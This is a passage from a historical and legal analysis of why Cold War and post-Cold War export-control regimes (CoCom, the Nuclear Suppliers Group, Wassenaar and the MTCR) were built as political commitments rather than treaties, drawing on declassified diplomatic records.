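- Norway had not decided, though a senior official expected it to agree reluctantly if the great powers did.

According to OTA, Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre suggested in a conference paper that publicity might have forced some members out of CoCom through domestic pressure or conflict with their own laws. The 1951 replies only partially support this. France and Italy clearly feared their voters, but the summary records no government threatening to leave. By July 1954 British MPs were openly discussing the controls, and one complained that Sweden and Switzerland could make the machine tools that British firms were waiting for permission to sell to Russia (Hansard 1954). CoCom survived this exposure, but its lists remained secret, so Cupitt and McIntyre may still have been right about fuller publicity.

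MPs could now ask questions, but they heard about major decisions only after governments had made them. In July 1958 a Foreign Office minister told the Commons that the Consultative Group had agreed to relax the embargo substantially, according to Hansard (1958). Parliament had no vote on the agreement.

In secret telegrams, officials said they feared elections, awkward questions and Soviet accusations of economic warfare. It is reasonable to infer that they chose the political form to avoid ratification, because a ratification debate would have brought the publicity they feared. But they did not mention a treaty vote, even though they could speak frankly in these telegrams. They may have discussed ratification elsewhere, or never seriously considered a treaty.

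Roger's theory fits the Europeans better than the Americans. French and Italian ministers feared that voters might think the controls went too far, while Acheson faced senators who wanted stricter controls. The Europeans had moved some way toward the American position. In January 1949 Britain's draft list covered 101 of the 161 items on the American 1A list, and by May 1951 CoCom's main embargo list covered about 90% of the items under an absolute American embargo. The Senate might still have thought a treaty based on the CoCom lists too weak and rejected it.

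### American aid as a substitute for legal obligation

Congress eventually found its own way to pressure the allies. It first softened the Senate's amendment by letting the president make exceptions, then replaced it with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act after Representative Laurie Battle. The House approved the bill unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, according to an editorial note in the State Department's published records. President Truman signed it on 26 October.

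The Battle Act required the US government to stop aid to countries that exported restricted goods to the Communist bloc. It penalized allies for breaking their CoCom promises, which is part of what a legal obligation is meant to do, but it did not make those promises binding. Unlike a treaty, it let the United States judge its allies' conduct and gave them no legal claim if the United States broke the same rules.

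The Act let the president continue aid to a country if he found that stopping it would be "clearly detrimental to the security of the United States". A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask CoCom for an exception, and OTA explains that CoCom's approval gave the president grounds for such a finding. The United States could then comply with the Act without cutting off aid to an ally.

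The United States never cut off aid under the Act. OTA says in one passage that it is unclear whether this was because the Act limited trade or because senior officials wanted to avoid confrontations. Elsewhere it attributes the lack of cutoffs to policy decisions and warns that this does not prove that the allies complied. The State Department told Congress each year which countries had received waivers, what they had sold and for how much, and this publicity may have deterred some sales.

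OTA compares American aid to Western Europe with Western Europe's trade with the East to show how much economic power Washington had over its allies. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and trade means exports plus imports.

| Year | Economic aid | Military aid | Total aid | Trade with Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.28 | None listed | 6.28 | 1.84 |
| 1950 | 3.82 | 0.04 | 3.86 | 1.47 |
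| 1951 | 2.27 | 0.60 | 2.87 | 1.76 |
| 1952 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 2.36 | 1.74 |
| 1953 | 1.26 | 2.87 | 4.13 | 1.70 |
| 1954 | 0.64 | 2.23 | 2.86 | 2.01 |
| 1955 | 0.46 | 1.54 | 2.01 | 2.46 |

In 1949 aid was more than three times as large as trade, and trade did not overtake it until 1955. Economic aid alone had fallen below trade by 1952, the first full year of the Battle Act, so the threat came to depend mostly on military aid. The comparison probably understates American leverage, because a dollar of aid was worth close to a dollar to the recipient, while a country that lost a dollar of trade lost only the profit or the convenience of buying from the East. The embargo also covered only part of that trade.

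### Did American leverage make a treaty unnecessary?

OTA believed that American economic leverage created CoCom and held it together in its early years. If so, the United States may not have needed a treaty, because its allies would cooperate as long as they depended on its aid. This rival explanation would account for CoCom's reliance on a political commitment without assuming that governments feared their parliaments. The Commerce Department's 1955 study gives the explanation some support, acknowledging that Marshall Plan aid made it easier for the Europeans to follow American policy.

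American officials disagreed about using this power. In the spring of 1950 the Commerce Department suggested withholding economic and military aid to force the Europeans to adopt controls as strict as the American ones. American firms had been complaining that their European competitors faced looser rules. The State Department objected. Thompson's memorandum to Acheson, *NSC review of export controls and security policy*, enclosed a paper arguing that the allies had cooperated mainly because they saw a common security interest. It warned that their enforcement would be "negligent and ineffective" if threats made them cooperate unwillingly.

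The State Department was willing to use some pressure. Lay (1950), in *East-West Trade*, circulated a proposal to the National Security Council that autumn in which the department again rejected coercion in the negotiations. But once the talks had ended, the department wanted to refuse allies certain American goods unless they promised not to send identical items to the Soviet bloc. It also wanted CoCom's members to withhold embargoed goods from Sweden and Switzerland unless those countries gave similar assurances. An ally that needed the American goods might not have seen much difference between this and coercion.

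Leverage helps explain why the Europeans joined, but it explains the lack of a treaty less well. If aid could persuade governments to restrict their own trade, it might also have persuaded them to sign something binding. The United States had a reason to want a treaty, because it would have bound the allies after Marshall Plan aid ended. A treaty would also have made the policy harder for later governments to undo, which is a reason politicians like treaties in Roger's account.

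A more plausible explanation combines the two views. Aid gave the European governments a reason to cooperate, while their domestic fears limited how publicly they could do so. In May 1951, Acheson told the French ambassador that he hoped France would drop its objections if publication proved necessary to continue economic aid. Even in that case, the State Department planned to minimize publicity.

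The leverage explanation also weakens over time. By 1979, OTA thought the members' growing ties with the East had removed whatever leverage the United States once had. European governments and Japan still considered CoCom useful, but they had not turned it into a treaty. American aid can no longer have been the reason, but they may have kept CoCom as a political commitment out of habit or because publicity was still a risk.

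## The view that suppliers wanted to choose their members and terms

The countries able to export sensitive technology may also have wanted to decide who would make the rules and how strict the rules would be. A treaty conference open to all states would have included buyers, who want easy access to the technology, and states with nothing to export. With a political commitment, a few suppliers can agree on the terms among themselves and then invite others to accept them.

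The wish to choose members doesn't by itself explain why suppliers avoided treaties, because treaties can be selective too. For example, the parties to the North Atlantic Treaty can admit a new member only if they all agree. The explanation is more convincing when a group needs a country that will accept only loose terms, as with France when the Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in the mid-1970s and Russia when Western governments replaced CoCom in the 1990s.

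### Kissinger's small meeting

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made using a Canadian reactor and American heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The Zangger Committee's list of nuclear exports left out technology, and France was not a member because it had refused to sign the NPT. Even before the Indian test, American officials worried that other suppliers would ignore the list if France sold the same items without safeguards.

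Expanding the Zangger Committee would not have solved this problem. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025) quotes Charles Van Doren, an American official, telling the British that the committee's link to the NPT made it unacceptable to exporters such as France. In hindsight, Van Doren thought the committee might have done better not to tie its conclusions to the treaty.

In August 1974 Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states and a larger, well-publicized conference. He chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage and more likely to reach agreement. According to an options paper in the State Department's published records, France would probably react better to a small conference, and a low profile might limit resentment among the countries left out, but Japan might not want to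 attend a small, "cartel-like" meeting.

The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. It proposed that suppliers require promises of peaceful use, IAEA safeguards and physical protection for what they sold. They would also be especially restrained in selling weapons-grade material and the technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, since both processes can produce material for a bomb. They might set stricter conditions for sales to unstable regions.

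### What France asked for

President Ford raised the idea with the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in December 1974. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ford suggests that suppliers could meet "outside the treaty", meaning the NPT. Giscard agreed in principle but was wary of the mechanism because of France's experience with CoCom. Both men wanted uniform rules without a central licensing body, according to an archive's summary of the talk, also titled *Memorandum of Conversation* (2023).

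Giscard's remark was probably about CoCom's power over its members' exports, not an objection to treaties. But Stewart found that France also opposed formality, refusing from the outset to "agree to the creation of institutions to formalize whatever agreement might be reached".

In talks early in 1975, French officials said they feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or being isolated at the conference and pressured to accept policies they disliked. They predicted that the group would agree only on the least common denominator. George Vest, a senior State Department official, replied that this was the nature of such activities. The Americans went ahead anyway because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France. They also worried that West Germany was about to sell nuclear technology to Brazil under loose safeguards.

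On 7 April the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, wrote to Kissinger with his government's conditions. Kissinger's reply, which survives in a telegram from the State Department (1975), accepted most of them:

- The suppliers would make decisions only by common agreement.
- Their meetings would be confidential and informal.
- No formal institution would enforce the decisions, and there could be exceptions to members' commitments.
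- Other suppliers would not discriminate against France for staying outside the NPT.
- As a general rule, decisions would not be retroactive, so they would not affect contracts that France had already signed.

Kissinger qualified the last promise, writing that specific situations might warrant special consideration, though France would still have to agree to any exception.

The letter settled much of the group's form before the group had met. It is good evidence that France would take part only if the arrangement was informal, but weaker evidence that the United States gave up a treaty to bring France in. Kissinger had chosen a discreet meeting eight months earlier, and there is no plan for a binding agreement in the American records described here. His bigger concession was probably the consensus rule, which gave France a veto over the safeguards that Washington wanted.

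### The dispute over full-scope safeguards

The main dispute was over how much of a buyer's nuclear industry the safeguards should cover. Under project safeguards, a country that buys a reactor lets the IAEA inspect that reactor and the material connected with it. Under full-scope safeguards, it must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, including any it built without help. States without nuclear weapons accept full-scope safeguards when they join the NPT, so the dispute was mainly about buyers outside the treaty, such as India and Pakistan.

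The seven suppliers first met in London on 23 April 1975. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council*, addressed to Kissinger, reports that the participants broadly agreed on peaceful-use promises, physical security, safeguards on the exports themselves and equal conditions for resale. But France would not require full-scope safeguards for sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. West Germany generally supported France, and the others would not accept stricter conditions than France did. The Americans therefore built their next draft around the strongest safeguards they thought France would accept.

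By September, British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers favoured full-scope safeguards and that two more would go along if France did. Canada pressed hardest for them. France replied that the requirement was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", which it had refused for itself. It suggested a "contamination" rule instead, under which safeguards would follow any material produced in an exported plant. France claimed that this would achieve almost the same result, but a country could still have built a separate plant with its own materials and kept inspectors out of it.

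Before the September meeting, Elliott and Lodal advised Kissinger not to take a "high road". They argued that the United States lacked the leverage to insist, that insisting would contradict its earlier assurances, and that the talks might collapse. Canada eventually gave way. In November the suppliers completed their guidelines without full-scope safeguards, and France agreed only to consider the idea in future.

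The United States did get something in return. Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier nuclear deals and put France and West Germany on record as restricting sensitive technology. France also planned to require its customers to place any future reprocessing plants under safeguards, even those built without outside help. According to *Page 36 from FCO 66751* (2023), a summary of a British letter, the Americans were relieved but decided not to brief other countries for fear of offending the French. France was evidently willing to tighten its policy as long as nobody could say others had forced it to.

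The guidelines left room for France to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, so the United States had to pursue the matter with France directly. In March 1976 Sauvagnargues told Kissinger that the sale was in keeping with the London principles and that he saw no reason not to sign, according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. France later announced that it would bar further exports of reprocessing technology, a decision Kissinger welcomed in the State Department's *Telegram 10323 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*. It eventually agreed to cancel the Pakistani sale.

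Britain proposed full-scope safeguards again in 1976. Most delegations supported it that November, and France had been the only opponent at the previous meeting, according to *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy*. In 1977 President Carter's officials dropped Kissinger's caution and lobbied for the requirement, but France and West Germany still objected. France talked of withdrawing or opposing further meetings. Washington persuaded France to stay, but the group soon stopped meeting.

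Stewart blames France's refusal for the years in which the suppliers did not meet. He argues that if they had kept meeting, they could have coordinated controls on the dual-use items Pakistan was buying for its enrichment programme. When Britain learned that Pakistan wanted inverters, which supply power to centrifuges, it had to approach other manufacturing countries one by one.

His evidence suggests that the United States was partly responsible. Carter's officials moved the debate over reprocessing to an international study of the fuel cycle, and Joseph Nye, who ran the policy, told Stewart that this had kicked the safeguards issue "into the long grass". In May 1978 French officials also told the British that they saw no need for another meeting but would not block one if there was a general wish for it.

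The group adopted full-scope safeguards in April 1992, almost 17 years after the dispute began. France had said in 1991 that it was ready to accept them, and it joined the NPT in August 1992. By then the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme had strengthened support for tighter controls, and the end of the Cold War had weakened France's reasons for staying outside the treaty.

### Choosing the next members

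The founders were also selective about who joined. In November 1975 they agreed to expand in stages, starting with countries that had shown interest, were actual or potential suppliers, or seemed likely to accept the group's objectives. Seven more countries joined in 1976: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden.

British records that Stewart examined show how the members chose whom to admit. Britain wanted to include the Netherlands, its partner in a uranium-enrichment company. The Americans agreed but feared that the discussions would have to start over if the Dutch joined before the group published its guidelines. They also worried that the Dutch might demand that enrichment technology go only to NPT parties, which would have offended France. The members considered Australia, a potential uranium supplier, but decided that inviting it would mean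 inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon too. They also discussed adding developing "customer" countries, perhaps including India and Pakistan, but made no decision.

These discussions are the best evidence that the founders valued control over membership for its own sake. Their need for loose terms to keep France in the group does not explain why they excluded Australia. At an open treaty conference, Niger and Gabon could have claimed seats, and the Dutch could have reopened negotiations on the text.

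### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom's division between Western members and communist targets no longer made sense after the Cold War. On 16 November 1993, its members agreed to close CoCom and create a successor. CoCom ended on 31 March 1994, and until the new group was ready, each government applied the old lists at its own discretion, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's account of its origins.

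Accounts differ over who started the process. Michael Lipson's *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (1999) reports that American officials traced it to talks between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, while one journalist said that Germany had demanded CoCom's end. The United States thought the embargo was hindering economic reform in Russia, and many members resented American dominance of the group. But the 1991 Gulf War had shown how advanced Iraq's weapons programmes were, so the members still wanted some form of joint control.

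Six countries that had cooperated with CoCom without being members, including Sweden and Switzerland, joined the talks in 1994. Russia was harder to include because it refused to give up its contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. In December 1994 the United States reportedly pressed to found the new group without Russia. The European members thought the group would be neither effective nor legitimate if Russia stayed out, and they and Japan were prepared to admit Russia first and resolve the issue of its sales to Iran later. The United States gave way in June 1995, and Russia joined the talks that September, along with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia.

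The first plenary, in April 1996, stalled over undercutting, where one member approves a sale that another has refused. Russia wanted to report such a sale only after completing it, while the other delegations wanted a report when a government issued the licence. Russia accepted the earlier notice in July, and 33 states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement. If a member licenses an item essentially identical to one that another member has refused within the past three years, it must tell that member within 60 days, but it does not need that member's consent.

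If the founders had kept CoCom's veto, Washington could have blocked the Iranian contracts that Moscow had just refused to abandon, and Moscow could have blocked Western sales. It seems unlikely that either government would have agreed to this. Michael Lipson also thinks the members gave up the veto partly because so many countries would rarely have agreed unanimously.

Russia was probably only one reason for national discretion. France and Germany resisted naming Iran and Iraq as targets. Paul Freedenberg, a former American export-control official, told Congress that any successor to CoCom would lack its discipline because the allies resented American dominance. A purely Western group might therefore have dropped the veto too. The change had little to do with legal form, since CoCom's veto had not rested on a treaty either.

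### Security, bargaining or norms

Michael Lipson (not the Charles Lipson who wrote about informal agreements) compares three explanations of Wassenaar's form. The realist explanation is that states cooperate against a common threat or because a dominant country makes them. This fits CoCom's end, because the Soviet threat had gone. It fits Wassenaar's creation less well, because the members could not agree on which countries were threats. The United States also could not dictate terms, because a trade war with its allies would have hurt Americans too, so a threat to start one would not have been credible.

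The neoliberal explanation is that states bargain over rules that serve their common interests, but the members disagreed about what problem they were trying to solve. The Americans thought governments would be tempted to cheat, so the group needed monitoring and enforcement. The Europeans thought the main problem was that national policies were not harmonized, and that punishing members would be counterproductive. Lipson argues that bargaining theory can describe either situation but cannot explain how members come to see the problem one way or the other.

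Lipson gives more weight than usual to norms, the shared ideas about how a responsible state behaves. Russia wanted to join the Western community of states in the early 1990s, and governments increasingly thought that international groups should be open to any country that met their standards. In principle, any state could join Wassenaar if it had adequate export controls, adhered to the main non-proliferation agreements and followed responsible policies toward Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. He thinks these norms explain Wassenaar's size and breadth better than the other theories do.

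Norms may explain why Western governments wanted Russia inside, but they explain less about the terms. Lipson's history is mostly about hard bargaining over Iranian contracts and undercut sales, and he acknowledges that some countries wanted to join because membership promised better access to Western technology. He does not test why Wassenaar's founders avoided a treaty, but he says that CoCom had set the precedent of an informal arrangement, so they may simply have kept the form they knew.

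### Power, or the price of including a holdout?

Critics see a club of powerful suppliers making rules for everyone else, and the founders worried about looking like a cartel. New histories of the nuclear rules, reviewed in *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues 2015), lend this view some support. In his introduction, Francis Gavin argues that the United States and the Soviet Union "colluded" to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because it served their national interests. But he also applies this argument to the NPT, which is a treaty. If powerful states can get what they want through a treaty too, power alone cannot explain why the suppliers chose a political commitment.

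Defenders can reply that a stricter arrangement would have left out France, the country that mattered most. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* describes an effort to reach a consistent interpretation of NPT obligations among major suppliers "in and outside of the NPT". France would hardly have accepted that description in 1975, since it insisted that its export policy had nothing to do with the treaty. But a political commitment let France follow much the same rules as the NPT's parties without admitting any duty under it.

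A political commitment was the quickest way to get France's cooperation, and without France the Americans expected to lose West Germany and Japan too. But it may not have been the only way. The Americans do not seem to have offered France a separate treaty with modest obligations and no link to the NPT, so nobody knows whether France would have signed one, though its refusal of formal institutions suggests that it would not have.

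The two motives therefore explain different decisions. The need to include a holdout explains the nuclear group's consensus rule and loose obligations, and partly explains national discretion at Wassenaar. The wish to control membership explains why the nuclear suppliers began with seven countries and left out Australia and the developing customers. Once France was inside, however, the others could not tighten the rules without its consent, which they did not get until 1992.

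## The case for a treaty and the missile regime's answer

The nuclear and chemical supplier groups work alongside treaties that ban or limit the weapons. No such treaty exists for missiles, so defenders of the MTCR have had to explain why the regime should not become a treaty. Richard Speier, a Pentagon official who helped negotiate the regime, gives the fullest explanation. Most of his reasons are objections to bargaining with countries that want missile technology, and they are much weaker against a treaty among suppliers alone.

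### What a treaty would offer

Speier, in *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, concedes that a treaty makes rules more stable and can provide for enforcement and verification, while the MTCR is only a common policy. In the American version of the guidelines, the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993), the United States says it has "decided" to act in accordance with them, but does not say it has an obligation to anyone to do so.

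The Condor II affair shows why enforcement matters. Condor II was an Argentine rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km, and American intelligence concluded in 1988 that Argentina meant to supply 200 missiles each to Egypt and Iraq. Within a year of the MTCR's founding, it emerged that firms from several member states were supplying the project (Bowen 1997, *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*). The members had no agreed way to respond together. The United States pressed Italy by blocking sales of American technology to one of the firms, SNIA-BPD, until Italy had dealt with American complaints. A treaty would have given every other member a legal claim against Italy, though Italy would still have had to police the firm itself.

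Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, suggested a legally binding agreement with clear export guidelines and a procedure for settling disputes. The agreement would also have guaranteed access to rocket technology for peaceful use, with safeguards to check that buyers did not divert it.

A treaty open to all states might also be more legitimate. *The MTCR and the Future of Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation* (Smith 2001) describes the regime as, in practice, a cartel that denies outsiders technology some members have in abundance. Smith argues that export controls work only while members alone hold the key technology, and that refusing customers gives other countries a reason to start selling. When the UN asked governments for their views on missiles, India called for a "global, inclusive, non-discriminatory" arrangement. Buyers would find it harder to dismiss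 the rules as a suppliers' device if they had helped to write them and the rules applied to everyone.

Smith himself doubted that a global ban would work. He thought that nobody would believe a promise by the five main nuclear powers to give up their missiles eventually, and that governments did not agree on what was wrong with owning missiles.

### Joyner's halfway house

In *Restructuring the Multilateral Export Control Regime System*, the legal scholar Daniel Joyner (2003) argued for a more formal system without a binding treaty. He drew on research at the University of Georgia that included a survey and interviews with officials from more than 20 countries. He complained, among other things, that the regimes give governments little guidance on which buyers are dangerous. This is hard to fix because the regimes decide by consensus, and changing that rule also requires consensus.

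Joyner proposed merging the four main regimes into one body, organized somewhat like the World Trade Organization. It would have more precise rules and a forum with authority to interpret them. To get around the veto, a few influential suppliers would found the new body themselves and let others join later.

He deliberately left the commitments non-binding, arguing that export controls touch national security so closely that governments asked to accept legal duties would either water down the rules or break them. He pointed to the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East-West agreement on security and human rights, as a precise text that was not legally binding. Two other lawyers he cites, David Gualtieri and Barry Kellman, had argued for binding rules.

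Joyner may have been wrong to give up on a legal duty while still arguing for an outside forum. Governments as wary of formal institutions as France was in 1975 might object to an outside forum ruling on their exports as much as to a legal duty, and a member that lost a ruling could still ignore it. His criticism of vague rules about buyers is stronger, because members could write clearer rules with or without a treaty.

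### Three proposals for a missile treaty

Speier discusses three proposals that went further and would have banned certain missiles worldwide.

The first grew out of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed less than eight months after the MTCR's announcement. The treaty eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviets and some Americans suggested extending the ban to all countries, an idea that became known as a Global INF.

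In 1992 some American arms controllers proposed Zero Ballistic Missiles, a treaty banning all ballistic missiles worldwide. It would have been easier to verify than a partial ban, because a country could not pass off an illegal missile test as a legal one. Canada later proposed a ban on ground-launched ballistic missiles with ranges of 300 to 5,500 km. A Canadian official told Speier that the answer lay in "enduring rules of international law".

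| | Missiles covered | Cruise missiles | Space launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR's strictest export controls | Able to carry 500 kg over 300 km | Covered | Covered |
| Global INF | Ground-launched, 500–5,500 km | Covered | Not covered |
| Zero Ballistic Missiles | All ballistic missiles | Not covered | Not covered, and parties would be offered the technology |
| Canadian proposal | Ground-launched ballistic missiles, 300–5,500 km | Not covered | Not covered |

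The three treaties would have banned the missiles themselves, whereas the MTCR only restricts exports. But none of the treaties covered space launchers, the rockets that put satellites into orbit. Speier considers this gap fatal because space launchers and long-range ballistic missiles use interchangeable hardware and factories.

### How seven governments negotiated the MTCR

The United States had restricted exports of space-launch technology since 1972. Its worries grew when South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India tested a space launcher in 1980. On 30 November 1982, in a directive called NSDD-70, President Reagan ordered American agencies to work with other suppliers on controlling nuclear-capable missiles and to treat civilian rocket technology just as strictly.

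Talks with Britain began around the end of that year. Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany soon joined, and all seven governments first met together in June 1983. Officially, the United States left out the Soviet Union because it would be simpler to start with close allies and invite others later. Bowen thinks it more likely that Washington expected Moscow to be uninterested or hostile, because the Soviets gained money and influence from selling missiles.

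Space launchers were the hardest issue. Bowen reports that the United States needed about 18 months to persuade all its partners to control them, which agrees with Speier's figure of a year and a half. The partners worried about joint space projects and about their relations with developing countries.

According to Ozga, the seven reached a consensus in March 1985 and agreed to apply the restrictions before they officially took effect. France then held up the announcement while it sought American concessions over the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific. The Canadian government said the guidelines were fully agreed in December 1986. The seven exchanged diplomatic notes on 16 April 1987, and even then France, Italy and West Germany issued no formal statement that they were taking part.

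Speier says the negotiators considered treaty features such as an adjudicating body and intrusive verification, but rejected them because missiles were too varied for rigid rules. A former State Department officer remembers it differently in a blog post, Colorado FSO's *MTCR* (2018). He writes that Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, wanted a restrictive treaty modelled on the NPT. The other governments refused because a treaty would offend developing countries that already resented the NPT, but they were more open to a suppliers' group. They were also resisting American pressure in CoCom and did not want to give Washington another forum for it.

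The post describes Speier as Perle's main assistant on missiles. If the officer is right, Speier was defending an outcome his own office had at first opposed. But the officer was writing from memory about three decades later, and he wrongly says Reagan had left office by the time the governments agreed.

Speier isn't a neutral witness either. He joined the Defense Department in 1982 to start its non-proliferation office and spent ten years designing, negotiating and carrying out the regime. Vann Van Diepen, who later led American work on the regime, warns in a foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995) that the account shows "a dislike of the State Department". British Foreign Office papers from around 1990 can be used to check some of Speier's claims about how the regime worked, but not his account of its founding.

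### Does a treaty permit what it does not prohibit?

Speier's first objection is that countries negotiating a treaty want assurance that it restricts only what it explicitly covers. Anything the text leaves out then looks permitted. If a missile treaty did not cover space launchers, an exporter could present the sale of one as approved by international law.

But exporters already argued this way under the MTCR. In 1989 France planned to transfer its Viking rocket motor technology to Brazil. When the United States protested, a French embassy spokesman replied that the MTCR explicitly allowed such transfers in certain circumstances. Ozga reports that British officials thought France was deliberately reading the rules loosely. China, which was not a member, developed the M-11 missile for export with a range of 280 km, just below the MTCR's threshold. Any rule with a published limit makes exports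 within that limit somewhat easier to defend.

A treaty may give governments a better excuse for a sale than a policy does, because it has more authority. Speier makes the related objection that exporters would choose the weaker of two rules, which he calls "venue shopping". He compares the MTCR's 300 km threshold with the 500 km threshold in a Global INF. Under the MTCR, a government should almost always refuse to let a supplier sell a ground-launched ballistic missile that can carry 500 kg over 400 km. Under a Global INF the missile would be legal, and the government could excuse the sale by saying that it had complied with the more binding rule.

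The treaty would be stricter for some other missiles. The INF ban has no minimum payload, so it would cover a missile with a 600 km range that is too small to carry 500 kg even 300 km. That missile falls outside the MTCR's strictest category. An exporter could cite whichever rule suited the sale.

Speier has some evidence that this happens. Iran and other non-aligned countries were already complaining that the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group were inconsistent with the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Still, the gap in his example comes from the choice of numbers. Canada's proposal started at 300 km and would have banned the 400 km missile. The treaty could also state that suppliers may set stricter limits, although buyers in the negotiations would probably resist such a clause.

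### Can a treaty leave room for judgement?

Speier also argues that the MTCR relies on judgement that would be hard to write into a treaty. Its lighter rules cover components and materials with many acceptable uses, including in anti-tank and air-defence missiles. Members review these exports case by case and exchange information "as necessary and appropriate". If that phrase were in a treaty, governments would need an authority to interpret it, perhaps something like CoCom, which took up a great deal of officials' time. Inspectors might also have to see sensitive missile technology, and could spread the knowledge they were supposed to contain.

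This argument does concern legal form, since vague wording is harder to apply as law than as policy. But treaties often set general standards and let each government apply them. The NPT's rule on nuclear exports does this, and the Arms Trade Treaty later required exporting states to assess risks case by case. Neither relies on a body like CoCom. Speier's objection is to a treaty with strict central enforcement. Governments can write a treaty without it, but they would lose part of what treaty supporters want.

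He also claims that active consultation among members is the best way to discipline the MTCR's flexibility. A British message of December 1991, summarized in Nonpro Archive's *Page 7 from FCO 177-110* (2023), suggests that the members were less keen on this than he implies. The United States had proposed that they notify each other of the exports they approved, but there was "little enthusiasm" for this at the plenary. The members, who were more willing to share intelligence about foreign missile projects than to report their own sales, agreed only to exchange information about approved exports voluntarily for six months.

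The political form has not kept all of the MTCR's rules flexible either. The thresholds that cover missiles also cover large surveillance drones, and New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* calls the regime "gravely out of date" for many of them.

### The price of including buyers

Speier's strongest argument is that the compensation states would seek for joining a missile treaty would help spread the technology for making missiles. The NPT promised states without nuclear weapons "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb, and he says some of them used this promise to come within weeks of having one. In missile talks, he expects the buyers to ask for space launchers, which supporters of Zero Ballistic Missiles had already offered.

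This results from inviting the buyers, whatever the legal form, as Speier's own example shows. Brazil had long been building a space launcher, the VLS, which Brazilian press reports in the early 1980s had linked to a nuclear weapons option. In practice, countries that wanted to join the MTCR had to end such programmes, a policy that helped persuade Argentina to dismantle Condor II. In September 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that new members should have to give up only "offensive ballistic missiles". Once they had joined, the United States would consider exports for their peaceful launch programmes. Speier describes this as rigging the regime for Brazil, which had joined by 1997.

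Because the MTCR was a political commitment, its members could make this kind of bargain without a treaty. They could bargain with one applicant at a time and refuse the others. At a global conference, Brazil could have allied with India and every other country that wanted launchers.

Outsiders sometimes favoured stricter rules. Ozga records that in May 1989 a Soviet deputy foreign minister favoured lowering the MTCR's limits to 200 kg and 150 km, which would have covered the Scud-B, a 280 km-range missile that his government was exporting. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 103-105 from FCO 46-8067* (2023) summarizes talks in London in which Soviet officials raised the idea of an "IAEA for space" and seemed open to a multilateral arrangement.

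It is unclear how seriously they meant it. According to Nonpro Archive's *Pages 10-11 from FCO 46-8067* (2023), the United States later argued against admitting the Soviets while they were still sending Scuds to Afghanistan. The MTCR's members could make Moscow wait until it changed its conduct, whereas a treaty open to all states would have let it join before it did so.

### How long the talks took

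Speier's last argument is that long negotiations weaken the controls already in place. Governments have few non-proliferation staff, and negotiating takes those staff away from reviewing exports. Governments also hesitate to protest against a sale when they need the seller's agreement in the talks, and exporters hurry to complete deals before the new rules take effect. He compares the MTCR with two treaties to show how long negotiations can last. The table below adds a code of conduct on ballistic missiles, a political commitment that grew out of debates in the MTCR and was negotiated by many countries.

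| Agreement | Legal form | Negotiating governments | Time to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Political commitment | 7 | Over 4 years |
| NPT | Treaty | Many more | About 7 years, plus ratification |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Treaty | Many more | Over 10 years, plus ratification |
| Code of conduct on ballistic missiles | Political commitment | More than 80 | About 3 years to an agreed draft |

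Speier's three cases cannot separate the effect of legal form from that of the number of governments, because seven governments negotiated the political commitment and many negotiated each treaty. He acknowledges that the number of governments and differences of opinion account for part of the gap. The code is a useful fourth case. Smith (2002) records in *Rules for the Road?* that the MTCR's members began debating it in 1999 and that more than 80 states had reportedly agreed on a draft by early 2002. So a large group can move quickly if the commitment is political. But the code's main measures were for states to explain their missile and space programmes and give notice of launches, a much smaller concession than giving up missiles or sales.

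The MTCR also took four years to set up, which is slow for such a small group. The seven governments took 21 months to get from their first joint meeting to the consensus of March 1985, and another 25 to announce the regime. Existing groups can move faster. The nuclear suppliers set up a working group on dual-use items in March 1991 and had draft texts after four meetings, according to Nonpro Archive's *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* (2023).

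Ratification is the only part of the delay that is clearly specific to treaties. Governments can partly remedy it by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, much as the seven MTCR governments applied their rules from 1985. Speier admits that controls slackened during the MTCR's own negotiation, so a political commitment may shorten the period of slack controls but does not avoid it.

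### A treaty among the seven

Speier does not address a narrower option, a treaty among the seven suppliers that other countries could join only by invitation. The suppliers had already agreed on the thresholds and on space launchers, so they would not have needed to compensate any buyers. They could have made the guidelines binding and still let each government decide individual licences.

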